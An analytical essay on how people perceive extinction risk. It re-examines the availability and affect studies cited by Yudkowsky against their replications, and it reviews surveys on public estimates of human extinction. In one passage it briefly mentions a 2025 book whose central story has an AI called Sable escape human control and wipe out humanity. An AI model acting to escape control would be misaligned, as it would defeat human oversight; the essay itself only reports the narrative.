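A cascade can mislead even careful people. Suppose 1,000 engineers each investigate whether a machine is dangerous, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting the right answer. They announce their conclusions one at a time. If the first two both say "dangerous", a third who found the machine safe may reasonably defer to them, since two investigations outweigh one. Everyone after her has the same reason to agree. If the first two disagree, their announcements cancel out and the next two start afresh. About 31 per cent of the time, nearly all the engineers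 will end up endorsing the wrong answer. If they instead voted by secret ballot on what each had found, the majority would almost never be wrong.

The same thing can happen if the first two engineers say "safe", so cascades can produce misplaced calm as well as alarm. An outsider can't judge how much evidence there is by counting the people who agree.

Fortune (2026) applied the idea to AI that September, in an article on why a warning of an AI apocalypse by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had spread so widely. It offered a cascade as a "less comfortable explanation" for the change in what people were willing to discuss. The article also described growing political resistance to the industry. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed AI companies, moved to pause or restrict data centre construction. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth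 about $130 billion in the first three months of the year.

A cascade could have contributed to this, but the figures are not strong evidence for one. People may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without thinking about extinction. Even a rapid increase in fear of AI could be a reasonable response to new information. To identify a cascade, researchers would have to show that people became more worried because others were talking about the danger.

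Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarm who writes for the technology site Techdirt, made a related complaint about the documentary *The AI Doc*. She thought the film absorbed the panic instead of investigating it, and objected to its opening with the worst predictions, including Yudkowsky's. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* had done for climate change. Both seem to expect a film to influence how seriously people take a danger, but they disagree about whether people currently take this one seriously enough.

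### Finding out which way people err

The availability heuristic predicts that people will neglect a danger when no example comes to mind and be alarmed by it when news or fiction has supplied one. Sunstein had already allowed for both. The two predictions are compatible if they apply to different dangers. For example, people may underrate the risk of a volcanic winter, which few films portray, and overrate the risk of a robot war. But a writer who picks whichever prediction fits after the fact can explain any result.

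To avoid this, researchers would first have to find out what people recall. They could ask one group to write down whatever comes to mind about a catastrophe and how easily it came, and ask another group to estimate its probability. If availability affects these estimates, people should give higher ones for catastrophes that come to mind easily than for equally likely ones that don't. The researchers would also need to record whether humanity survives in the stories people remember.

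They could then change what people remember. Suppose 400 people estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction this century, and half of them have just watched a film about it. If the average estimate is 5 per cent among those who watched the film and 2 per cent among the rest, the film has raised people's estimates. But this doesn't show whether the film corrected an underestimate or created an overestimate, because nobody knows the right answer.

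Forecasts of smaller events would help show whether vividness distorts people's estimates. If people gave a 10 per cent chance to each of 100 events that resemble film plots, and only three happened, they would be overrating vivid events. If they also gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 dull events, and six happened, they would be underrating dull ones. It would then be reasonable to expect the same errors in their estimates for catastrophes that can't be tested this way, though this would not be certain.

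The blogger Scott Alexander recommends a similar practice for individuals in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was guilty of absurdity bias. Alexander takes AI risk seriously and knows that many people find it absurd. He replied that every argument eventually rests on something the arguer considers too absurd to question, so nobody can entirely avoid such judgements. But people can keep track of their predictions. If things they give a 1 per cent chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing ideas too quickly.

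Researchers would also have to measure concern and action separately, since the fatalists Pinker describes think a catastrophe is likely and do nothing. To test for a cascade, they could follow the same people over time and check whether their estimates of the risk rise after new evidence or after more coverage. They could also compare anonymous answers with public ones. If people sound much more worried in public, fear of disapproval is probably part of the reason.

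### Yudkowsky's 2025 book

People may also sound less worried in public than they are. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development. A later chapter, titled "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", points to a reason for inaction that involves no mistake about probability, since a person can believe in the danger and keep quiet for fear of sounding alarmist.

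This resembles the bystander apathy in the 2008 chapter. It is also the second motive in an availability cascade, working in the opposite direction. Suppose seven members of a ten-person committee privately fear AI, but each will say so only after two others have spoken. Nobody speaks, and each of the seven concludes that her fear is unusual. If two of them speak first anyway, the other five will follow, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

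Fear of sounding alarmist and a lack of remembered examples can both lead people to neglect a risk, so Yudkowsky's emphasis on one explanation does not mean he has given up the other. The two problems call for different remedies, though. People who keep quiet need to know that others agree with them, while people who can't imagine the danger may need an example.

The middle part of the book is a detailed story in which an AI called Sable escapes human control and humanity dies out. In 2008 Yudkowsky had warned against trusting detailed forecasts and against treating films as evidence. The story may improve the estimate of the risk made by a reader who thought extinction impossible because she could not picture it, but it may worsen the estimate of someone who has already seen too many films about killer machines.

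## The citations checked against the papers and their replications

Yudkowsky expected some readers of his 2008 chapter to doubt the experiments in it, and imagined one suggesting that a result would go away if the design changed. He had no room to answer in detail, so he referred such readers to the original papers and wrote, "The obvious manipulations have already been tried, and the results found to be robust." The same sentence appears in his August 2006 draft.

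He was speaking of the whole heuristics-and-biases programme, and his best support comes from the conjunction fallacy. In the most famous experiment on it, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations, and 89 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave 125 students a question that seems hard to misread, a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students would win $25 if their chosen sequence came up during 20 rolls. Sixty-five per cent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, although the longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does.

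The studies of causes of death had been tested less in this way. Lichtenstein and colleagues used two kinds of participants, two ways of asking and two starting figures, and found large errors every time. But they also mentioned changes that seemed to help. Karl Teigen's work suggested that people flatten their estimates less when they divide up a total in percentages, though Lichtenstein's group doubted that this would work for causes of death, because the most common cause kills a million times as many people as the rarest. In another study, people who had to think hard of specific examples before estimating were less affected by availability. In a third, people estimated better after breaking a question into parts. For road deaths, the parts might be the number of Americans, the number of car trips each one takes and the chance of dying on a trip.

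Lichtenstein and colleagues also admitted that their results disagreed with earlier laboratory work about as often as they agreed with it. For example, people in the earlier work judged concrete, easily pictured words to be rarer than equally common abstract ones, although availability would suggest the opposite.

### Accidents, disease and other figures

In a comment on Yudkowsky's blog post *Availability* around 2011, a reader called MoreOn checked the 1978 paper for the claim that people think accidents kill about as many people as disease. MoreOn copied the average ratios correctly, 1.62 for the students and 11.6 for the League of Women Voters, against a true ratio of 15.4, but described them the wrong way round, as if both groups had thought accidents killed more people. In the paper, an average above 1 means that the group leaned towards the right answer, disease. Anyone who takes the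 comment literally will think the League members were wrong by a factor of about 180, when their average was only a quarter too low.

The two groups of students who estimated yearly deaths directly made the same error as those who judged pairs. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for three groups totaling 181 students, but not for the 77 League members, the only participants who were not students. The chapter doesn't say who the participants were, so a reader would naturally apply the claim to the public.

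Even when applied only to the students, the phrase "thought that accidents caused about as many deaths as disease" may be misleading. Only 57 per cent of those who judged pairs chose disease, and the average combines their ratios with those of the students who chose accidents. Suppose that 57 students in 100 think disease kills 31 times as many people as accidents, and the other 43 think the reverse. The geometric mean of their answers is 31^(0.57 − 0.43), or about 1.6, which is what the researchers found, yet none of these students thinks the two are equal. MoreOn regretted that the paper gives no standard deviation, and this example shows why it would have been useful.

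MoreOn added that people were generally bad at picking the deadlier cause only when the true ratio was below 2 to 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded much the same, but there are exceptions. Lightning, for example, killed 52 times as many people as botulism, yet only 37 per cent of the students and 45 per cent of the League members chose it.

Some of Yudkowsky's other figures are right and some are slightly off. According to the edited text of *Availability*, suicide is twice as frequent as homicide. In the study's statistics it was 1.3 times as frequent, though the researchers suspected that official records undercount suicides. The participants did make the error he described. Fewer than a third of either group chose suicide as the more frequent, and on average the students thought homicide was about five times as common as suicide, while the League members thought it was about seven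 times as common.

The chapter is also correct that people thought homicide caused more deaths than diabetes or stomach cancer, but again only for students, because the League members never compared those causes. Cancer of the digestive system killed five times as many Americans as homicide, but one group of students estimated 4,878 deaths from digestive cancer and 8,441 from homicide, and the other estimated 2,209 and 3,691.

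These slips do little harm to the argument, but they remain in the edited text on the website Read the Sequences. The sentences about accidents and flood insurance that readers quoted in their 2007 comments are still there word for word. Yudkowsky (2007) also put the draft chapter on his own website, under a licence that lets anyone copy it as long as the text is unaltered, so anyone who shares the draft has to keep its figures.

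### Who wrote about the flood plains

The most important quotation in the availability argument has two attributions. It describes people on flood plains as prisoners of their experience, who treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. The 2006 draft and the printed chapter credit it to Kates's 1962 study. The edited blog post credits it to *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, a 1993 article by Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros.

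Kates is much more likely than Kunreuther and his colleagues to have written the passage. His paper was about how people who manage property on flood plains see floods, and so is the passage, whereas the title of the 1993 article suggests that it is about insurers. Perhaps Kunreuther and his colleagues quoted Kates, and Yudkowsky took the passage from their article and credited it to them in the post. The draft that names Kates is a year older than the post, so Yudkowsky can't have discovered the right source later.

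The mistake makes the evidence look better than it is. The conclusion comes from a geographer's field study that was already 45 years old when the post appeared. A reader of the post would think that three economists and psychologists had reached it in the 1990s, with three decades of insurance research to draw on. The study's age doesn't make it wrong, but readers should know what kind of evidence it is.

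The chapter gives no source for its claim that people refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. The post makes the same claim shortly before citing the 1993 article, which may have been meant to support that claim too.

### Why rare causes seem too common

People's tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones can arise without memorable examples. Suppose a woman has to estimate how many people die of a disease she has barely heard of. Her hunch is 10 a year, but she knows her hunches are unreliable and that a typical cause on the list kills about 1,000. A sensible compromise might be 100. If her hunch about another disease is 100,000, the same compromise gives 10,000. If both hunches were right, she has overestimated the rare disease tenfold and underestimated the common one tenfold, without thinking of any victims of either.

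Psychologists call this regression, because estimates based on poor information move towards the average. It should be strongest where people know least. The 1978 paper allows a rough check, because some participants judged pairs of English words or occupations instead of causes of death. In the table, a higher correlation means that the average judged ratios followed the true ones more closely. The last column comes from the line the researchers fitted to each set of answers, and it would be 10 without any flattening.

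| What people compared | Correlation with the truth | Rise in the judged ratio when the true ratio rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Words (students) | .90 | 10.7 times |
| Occupations (students) | .81 | 6.9 times |
| Causes of death (League members) | .75 | 5.0 times |
| Causes of death (students) | .69 | 3.7 times |

As regression predicts, the groups that knew less flattened the ratios more. The table has only four rows, and the lists covered different ranges, but the result is another reason not to treat the primary bias as evidence for availability.

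In 2005, Ralph Hertwig, Thorsten Pachur and Stephanie Kurzenhäuser tested four mental processes that people might use to judge which of two risks kills more people. They compared the choices each process predicted with people's actual choices, and two processes did best, almost equally well. In one, people recall cases among their own acquaintances, which is a form of availability. In the other, they have a rough sense of how common each risk is, and their estimates regress towards the average. The choices could not show which of the two people use.

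Yudkowsky's first example of availability has a similar problem. Most people guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, although the reverse is true. The usual explanation is that words are easier to find by their first letter. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, all of which are more common as the third letter. Of those people, 105 thought most of the five were more common as the first letter. But of the 20 consonants the researchers considered, 12 are more common as the first letter. So a person who always answered "first" would be right about most consonants but wrong about all five in the study.

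Peter Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer returned to the question in 1998 with German speakers and a broader choice of letters. People's estimates followed the true frequencies but varied less, and neither of two versions of the availability heuristic predicted the estimates well. Yudkowsky used the letter R only as an illustration and could have replaced it, but it is an awkward choice for the first experiment in a chapter whose results he describes as robust.

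### People in the news and people one knows

The most serious challenge concerns the claim that newspapers distort people's estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that people overestimate dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate undramatic ones, such as those from diabetes. Pachur points out that they based this on which causes lay above and below their fitted curve, and never tested the difference statistically. The idea still became very popular. Pachur quotes Kahneman, who wrote in 2011 that media coverage warps people's estimates of causes of death.

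Pachur searched 816 articles for later studies that used at least half of the original 41 causes. Only two had also measured media coverage, the 2005 study in Germany and a 2012 study in Switzerland. He ranked the causes by how many people they killed, how much coverage they received and how deadly people thought they were. He then tested whether dramatic causes ranked too high in coverage or in people's estimates.

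The results are Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A value of 8 means the data are eight times as probable if dramatic and undramatic causes differ as if they do not. A value of 0.2 means the data are five times as probable if there is no difference.

| Data | Are dramatic causes overrepresented in the media? | Do people overestimate dramatic causes? |
|---|---|---|
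| United States, 1978 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three combined | 2,430 | 0.14 |

Dramatic causes receive too much coverage, although the German result is weak by this measure. (It rises to 62 with 250 people's ratings of how dramatic each cause is.) People's estimates follow the same pattern only in the American data. With all three sets combined, dramatic causes ranked about ten places too high in coverage, out of 41, compared with undramatic ones. They ranked only about one place too high in people's estimates, which could easily be chance.

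This is good evidence against a large effect, but the paper's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", overstates the result. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates from studies that had not measured coverage, the Bayes factor was 0.40, which he calls inconclusive. His method also compares only how people rank the causes. A student who thought that heart disease killed a thousand people a year and botulism killed five hundred would be badly wrong about both numbers but would still rank them correctly.

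Pachur's method of classifying causes as dramatic or undramatic also makes the effect easier to find in the 1978 data. The classification was based on remarks in the original papers, and some of those remarks described causes that the researchers' students had over- or underestimated. Botulism, for example, counts as dramatic because the researchers listed it among the overestimated causes they called "sensational". The separate ratings avoid this problem, and with them the American result is a little weaker, at 6.2. The classification also leaves out suicide, so this part of the analysis doesn't include the comparison of homicide and suicide in Yudkowsky's post.

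In all three countries, the number of deaths from each cause among the people participants knew did predict their estimates. Pachur's Bayes factor for this was about 120, even after he controlled for the true frequencies. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already reported a sign of this in 1978. They had asked 61 other students whether a relative, a friend or anyone else they knew had died of each cause. The answers correlated at .90 and .88 with the direct estimates of the two student groups, while the number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated at only .56 and .54. But newspaper reports better predicted which causes the students misjudged, given their true frequency, and people remembered that result.

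Relying on acquaintances is fairly sensible, because in all three countries deaths among people's acquaintances were a somewhat better guide to the true ranking than media coverage was. Pachur suggests that people can remember a death from the news and still discount it because they know the news is unrepresentative.

These results weaken the step in Yudkowsky's argument about newspapers but arguably support the one about floods. People still seem to judge by examples they remember, mainly those from their own lives, which is much closer to Kates's picture of residents who learn from their own river. Nobody has known anyone who died in a human extinction, so people who judge this way would have no examples of it to draw on.

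The same results weaken the claim that films make people overestimate catastrophes. The Swiss participants counted the deaths they could recall from films, novels and the news, and this count did not predict their estimates. However, people can discount a film about cancer because they know people who have had the disease. They may rely more on films when they have no other examples of a danger, and none of these studies covered a danger of that kind.

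In the 2012 study, Pachur, Hertwig and Florian Steinmann also compared availability with affect. Cases among acquaintances best predicted how many deaths people attributed to a cause. Feelings mattered more when people rated how risky a cause seemed or how much it would be worth paying to prevent a death from it. The measured influence of feelings can therefore depend on which of these judgments a survey asks for.

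Much of this evidence was available when Yudkowsky vouched for the results. Seven of the ten later sets of estimates that Pachur analysed had appeared by 2006, including one from the 2001 study by Benjamin and others that Bostrom had cited. Nobody had yet put them together, so Yudkowsky can't fairly be blamed for missing the pattern. But a diligent reader who followed the advice to consult the primary literature would have found some papers that conflicted with the famous one.

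### Risks and benefits, repeated

The experiments on affect have held up better. In his post *The Affect Heuristic*, Yudkowsky reports that information about high benefits made people see lower risks in reactors, natural gas and food preservatives, and that information about higher risks made them see lower benefits, "and so on across the quadrants". This slightly overstates the results, because Finucane and colleagues used three texts that played down benefits, and two of them did not make the technology seem riskier.

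Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2022, in two larger studies. They again found a strong inverse relation between people's judgements of risk and benefit for all three technologies, but people who read about low benefits did not change their ratings of risk. The exceptions in the original data were therefore probably not just noise.

This asymmetry suits Yudkowsky's purpose quite well, because he was worried about people who hear good news about a technology and relax about its dangers, and that part of the finding replicated. The part that did not replicate would matter to anyone explaining exaggerated fear, for example by arguing that people think AI is dangerous because they have heard it is useless. The replication does not settle whether feeling causes the effect.

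In his other sentence about the paper, Yudkowsky writes that time pressure "greatly increased" the inverse relation. His wording resembles the summary by Slovic and colleagues, which somewhat overstated the original results. He may have taken it from a summary of this kind, since he recommends another article by Slovic for further reading in the post. Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment with the persuasive texts but not the one with time pressure, so their successful replication is not evidence for this claim.

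### How later readers went back to the evidence

During the 2010s, in what became known as the replication crisis, psychologists discovered that many well-known findings did not reappear when other laboratories repeated the experiments. MoreOn's comment dates from about the time the crisis began. In it, MoreOn compares Yudkowsky's sentence with the paper he cited, but does not address whether the paper's result would replicate.

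Readers of the post on affect mostly questioned what the experiments meant. One thought it reasonable for people to pay more to insure a clock they love, because they would need more consolation if they lost it. Several asked how many jelly beans people were allowed to draw, since someone who can keep drawing should prefer the bowl with seven red beans to the bowl with one. The reader who defended the clock owner also tried to look up the jelly bean study, but found all the links broken.

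Another commenter asked whether people who do badly on "tricky hypotheticals" make the same mistakes with problems they care about. This question matters more to the argument about extinction than any of the complaints about jelly beans, because even an experiment that replicates perfectly might not show how people think about the death of everyone they know.

In a comment on the availability post, a reader called J.C. Scaly said that Yudkowsky had left out the main reason why availability misleads people. Scaly thought remembered examples were a poor sample because there are usually fewer than ten, mostly from one's own neighbourhood and social group, and had begun to label beliefs based on them as untrustworthy. The statistical point is sound, but Pachur's results suggest that Scaly undervalued acquaintances as a source, since they were a better guide than the news, at least for common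 causes of death.

Writers still use the posts without taking these corrections into account. For example, a LessWrong essay, *The Halo Defense*, linked to the post on affect in July 2026. The table shows the current status of each claim. Except where it mentions affect, the last column refers to the argument that people underrate extinction because they remember no example of it.

| Claim | Present standing | Does the extinction argument need it? |
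|---|---|---|
| People judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind | Supported for deaths among acquaintances, though regression explains some of the same results | Yes |
| More people than not misjudge the position of the letter R because of availability | Doubtful. The original letters were unusual, and a later study favoured regression | No |
| People overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones | The pattern is real, but regression or anchoring may explain it | No. It suggests overestimation if anything |
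| People think accidents kill as many as disease | True of the average answers of three student groups, false for the League members | No |
| Suicide is twice as frequent as homicide | 1.3 times in the study | No |
| Newspapers report too many dramatic deaths | Supported in all three countries, weakly in Germany by one measure | No |
| People's errors follow newspaper coverage | Found in 1978, but not in the German or Swiss data | No, but the opposite argument, that stories make people overestimate, needs something like it |
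| People on flood plains treat past floods as the worst possible | Kates's observation of 1962, credited to others in the blog post | Yes. It is the main support |
| Good news about a technology's benefits makes it seem less risky | Replicated in 2022, though bad news about benefits did not make it seem riskier | No, but the separate argument from affect does |
| Time pressure greatly strengthens the inverse relation | Overstated. The size of the effect depends on the measure | No |

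## What people say when asked about extinction, 2015 to 2026

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there should be an experimental literature on existential risks, few researchers had asked the public about them. Psychologists and pollsters have since asked more than ten thousand people how likely human extinction is, how bad it would be, or what governments should do about it.

### Estimates of the chance of extinction

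In a web survey of 2004, 45 per cent of 600 people believed that humans would become extinct, but many of them expected it to take 500 to 1,000 years. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, asked about the next 100 years instead. Early in 2013 they surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Twenty-four per cent put the chance that humans would be "wiped out" in that time at 50 per cent or more, and 54 per cent said the same about the end of "our existing way of life". (Pinker took his evidence on fatalism from this survey.)

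People answered on an 11-point scale, from 0 for almost no chance to 10 for practical certainty. The average answer for extinction was 2.47, which the researchers read as a 25 per cent chance. This scale has few options for low estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 has to choose between 0 and 1, and 1 counts as about 10 per cent. If such people split evenly between the two, their average is 5 per cent, fifty times what they believe. Rounding can't explain the quarter of people who answered 5 or higher. But more than half of that quarter answered 5 or 6, and some of them may have meant only that they didn't know.

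Americans were the most pessimistic, with 30 per cent giving extinction a chance of at least 50 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in Britain. Eckersley (2015) linked this to the strength of Christian fundamentalism in the United States and its belief in a coming apocalypse. The survey gives this some support. Across the four countries, 58 per cent of those who gave extinction at least an even chance agreed that "we are facing a final conflict between good and evil", compared with 29 per cent of everyone else. Some people's high estimates may therefore express a religious belief of the kind Hughes described and have little to do with remembered disasters or films.

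More recent estimates look much lower, though part of the difference comes from reporting medians. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two groups of Americans, 185 and 251 people, for the chance of extinction this century. The median was 5 per cent in both groups. A minority gave very high answers, which raised the averages to 20 and 15 per cent, not far below the 2013 average. The median among 143 Chinese participants was 15 per cent, but with samples this small the difference between the countries could be chance. About three-quarters of each group answered 1 per cent or more.

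Other Americans have given far smaller numbers. When the social scientist Spencer Greenberg asked people about extinction within 50 years, over 30 per cent put the chance below 1 in 10 million. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites this as a reason why people seldom discuss the survival of humanity as a priority. The shorter period, 50 years rather than a century, could hardly account for a difference of this size. The wording also differed, since Greenberg asked about humanity going extinct and Randle and Eckersley asked about its being wiped out. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* singled out this difference as worth testing.

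### One sample, two answers

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same sample of 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100 in two ways. It first asked for a percentage, and the median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). When people then filled in the missing number in "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

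The table adds the answers of two groups from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

| Event by 2100 | Public, percentage | Public, "1 in X" with examples | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |

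The public's estimate of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events. Because it made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which was responsible. Readers argued about this under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One blamed the format, because people see odds mostly for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages for elections and other open contests. Another suspected that the examples, which included lightning strikes and a newborn becoming president, had lowered the answers. To separate the two explanations, that reader proposed giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group everyday examples, such as a die landing on five, as odds.

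The median answers kept roughly the same proportions in both formats. AI made up two-fifths of the total risk when people answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds. Perhaps people have some idea which dangers are larger but almost no idea what probability to give them. The students studied by Lichtenstein and colleagues were also much better at picking the deadlier of two causes than at estimating how many times deadlier it was.

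This result is awkward for the availability argument because it supports either side. Yudkowsky claimed in his blog post that people give events they can't remember a probability of zero. The same sample produced one estimate far from zero, 5 per cent, and another that is close enough to zero for most purposes, 1 in 15 million. In the post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute suggested that people mostly treat a very small probability as zero, then give it too much weight once asked to think about it. It called this the "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting. If that is right, a survey can't measure how people think about extinction when nobody is asking them about it.

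### Too low compared with what?

Whether the public's estimate is too low depends on what it is compared with. The public's 5 per cent is about right by the experts' estimate and five times too high by the superforecasters'. The "1 in X" answer is far too low by either standard, since the experts' figure is 900,000 times as high and the superforecasters' 150,000 times. But nobody knows how far the experts' estimates would have moved if the institute had first told them about lightning. An employee of the institute expected people used to probabilities to be less easily swayed, which is plausible, but a reader replied that even a much smaller drop would greatly change the figures people quote.

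The experts are also not a neutral sample of scientists, so their median partly reflects who chooses to enter the field. Forty-two per cent of them had attended effective altruism meetups, where existential risk is a common subject, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This doesn't make the experts wrong, because people who think a danger is large have good reason to study it and to meet others who do.

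*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group materially changed the other's mind.

Mortality statistics settled such disagreements for botulism and stroke. For extinction, the best substitute depends on the danger. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that there is enough data on asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions to make a decent estimate of how often very dangerous ones occur, though not of how well people would cope. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend drawn from them would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. It would also describe present systems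 rather than the ones that worry people. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, likewise concludes that estimates involving unprecedented events are deeply uncertain.

Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent and another puts it at 1 in 15 million. If humanity survives, the evidence would favour the second by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1, because the first gave survival a 95 per cent chance and the second almost 100 per cent. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. The institute plans to have people who disagree name nearer events in advance that would change their minds about the long-term risk, and then check whether those events happen. This could discredit some of the reasons behind a forecast, but it wouldn't supply the true probability.

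A writer who reports that the public underestimates extinction is comparing one group's judgement with another's. 80,000 Hours does this openly by setting Greenberg's figures beside those of researchers who think the risks are over 1,000 times higher. The comparison may be fair, but it relies on trusting the researchers, so it can't also be evidence that they deserve trust.

### Killing everyone or killing most people

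Few people share the attitude that troubled Yudkowsky, that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. In the studies by Coleman and colleagues, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and only 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good. Perhaps more surprisingly, between a fifth and just over a quarter thought it would be neither.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked whether people see extinction as far worse than a catastrophe with survivors. They had participants rank three outcomes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and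 80 per cent dead, or between 80 per cent and 100 per cent dead. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because only the death of everyone destroys the whole human future, and he expected most people to disagree.

Of the British participants who saw the plain version, 23 per cent chose the second difference. Other participants saw one of four changed versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. The third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it recovered, and none if everybody died. The fourth said that humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct. The table gives the percentage who thought the second difference greater, and a dash marks a version that the group did not see.

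| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The American study repeated the British one with a new sample and gave much the same results, except that sterility no longer made a statistically significant difference. (The last column covers 65 readers of effective altruist newsletters and online groups who named existential risk as their most important cause, so "working on" is a slight exaggeration for some of them.)

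Schubert and colleagues explain the plain result in two ways. People feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths, and they forget about the long term unless somebody mentions it. In the first explanation, feeling plays almost the opposite role to the one it has in Yudkowsky's chapter. Yudkowsky thought that people feel too little about enormous numbers of dead, whereas here strong feeling for the dead seems to keep people from noticing that the future is lost too.

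Scope neglect is a poor explanation of these answers. With eight billion people alive, the first difference, the loss of 80 per cent, is 6.4 billion deaths, and the second, the loss of the last 20 per cent, is 1.6 billion. Someone who considers only the number of deaths and counts each one equally should say that the first difference is four times as large, which agrees with the most common answer. Someone whose concern rises only slowly with each extra death would also say that the first difference is greater, so answers to the plain version of the question don't show which way a person is reasoning. The other versions suggest that people leave out the future. The proportions were the same in the version about zebras, but nearly twice as many British participants thought the loss of the last 20 per cent was the greater one.

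Half of the British participants and most of the Americans still chose the first difference after reading the reminder, so not everyone who leaves out the future does so by oversight. They may value people who don't yet exist less than Parfit did, a view many philosophers share. The reminder also made it fairly clear which consideration the researchers had in mind, so some of those who chose the second difference may have done so to please them.

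These judgements can help explain why people don't single out extinction from other huge disasters, but not why they would neglect it altogether. Somebody who thinks the death of 80 per cent of people is nearly as bad as the death of everyone has a strong reason to prevent both.

A later experiment gives better evidence of scope neglect. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median was 20 per cent. Half of the participants had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people, and their median for extinction was 9.5 per cent. Comparison therefore reduced scope neglect, as it did in the earlier surveys on saving lives.

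If deaths are what count, it did not help nearly enough. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city. By that arithmetic, even if the city's destruction were certain, people should put extinction first once its chance passed 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01 per cent. This assumes that a government could reduce both risks equally well, which people may reasonably doubt, but the doubt would have to be very strong to account for a factor of several hundred.

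### What people would do about it

People express quite high concern about extinction when they are asked about it by itself. In the first American group that Coleman and colleagues surveyed, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Yet 71 per cent of the group estimated the risk to be lower than the level they required for it to be the top priority, so at least a third must have done both. People can easily agree with a solemn statement, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they want done.

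When the second American group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. The ranks given to extinction were more spread out than if people had assigned them at random, which suggests that many people put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

The results also depend on how the comparison is set up. When Americans weighed extinction against five current issues on a scale from −3 to +3, they leaned slightly towards extinction, with an average of 0.54. Schubert and colleagues found something similar when they asked 183 Americans whether funding work on extinction mattered more than funding other areas of government, such as education and healthcare. The average answer was 5.4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant equally important.

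If people based these priorities on probability, changing how they think about probability should change the priorities. The question about the city led people to accept a lower threshold for treating extinction as the top priority, but it didn't change their trade-offs between extinction and current issues. Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants a 10 to 15 minute lesson in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size, which didn't change how they prioritised extinction either. Neither experiment tried to raise people's estimates of the risk, so a higher estimate might still matter. But the results make it less safe to assume, as Yudkowsky mostly does in his list of reasons, that inaction comes from a low estimate.

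Two other explanations of inaction found little support. Hardly anyone thought the problem was hopeless, since 92 per cent of the first group believed humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Nor did people think it was someone else's problem in principle, though they rated governments' ability to help at 5.8 out of 7 and ordinary citizens' at only 3.0.

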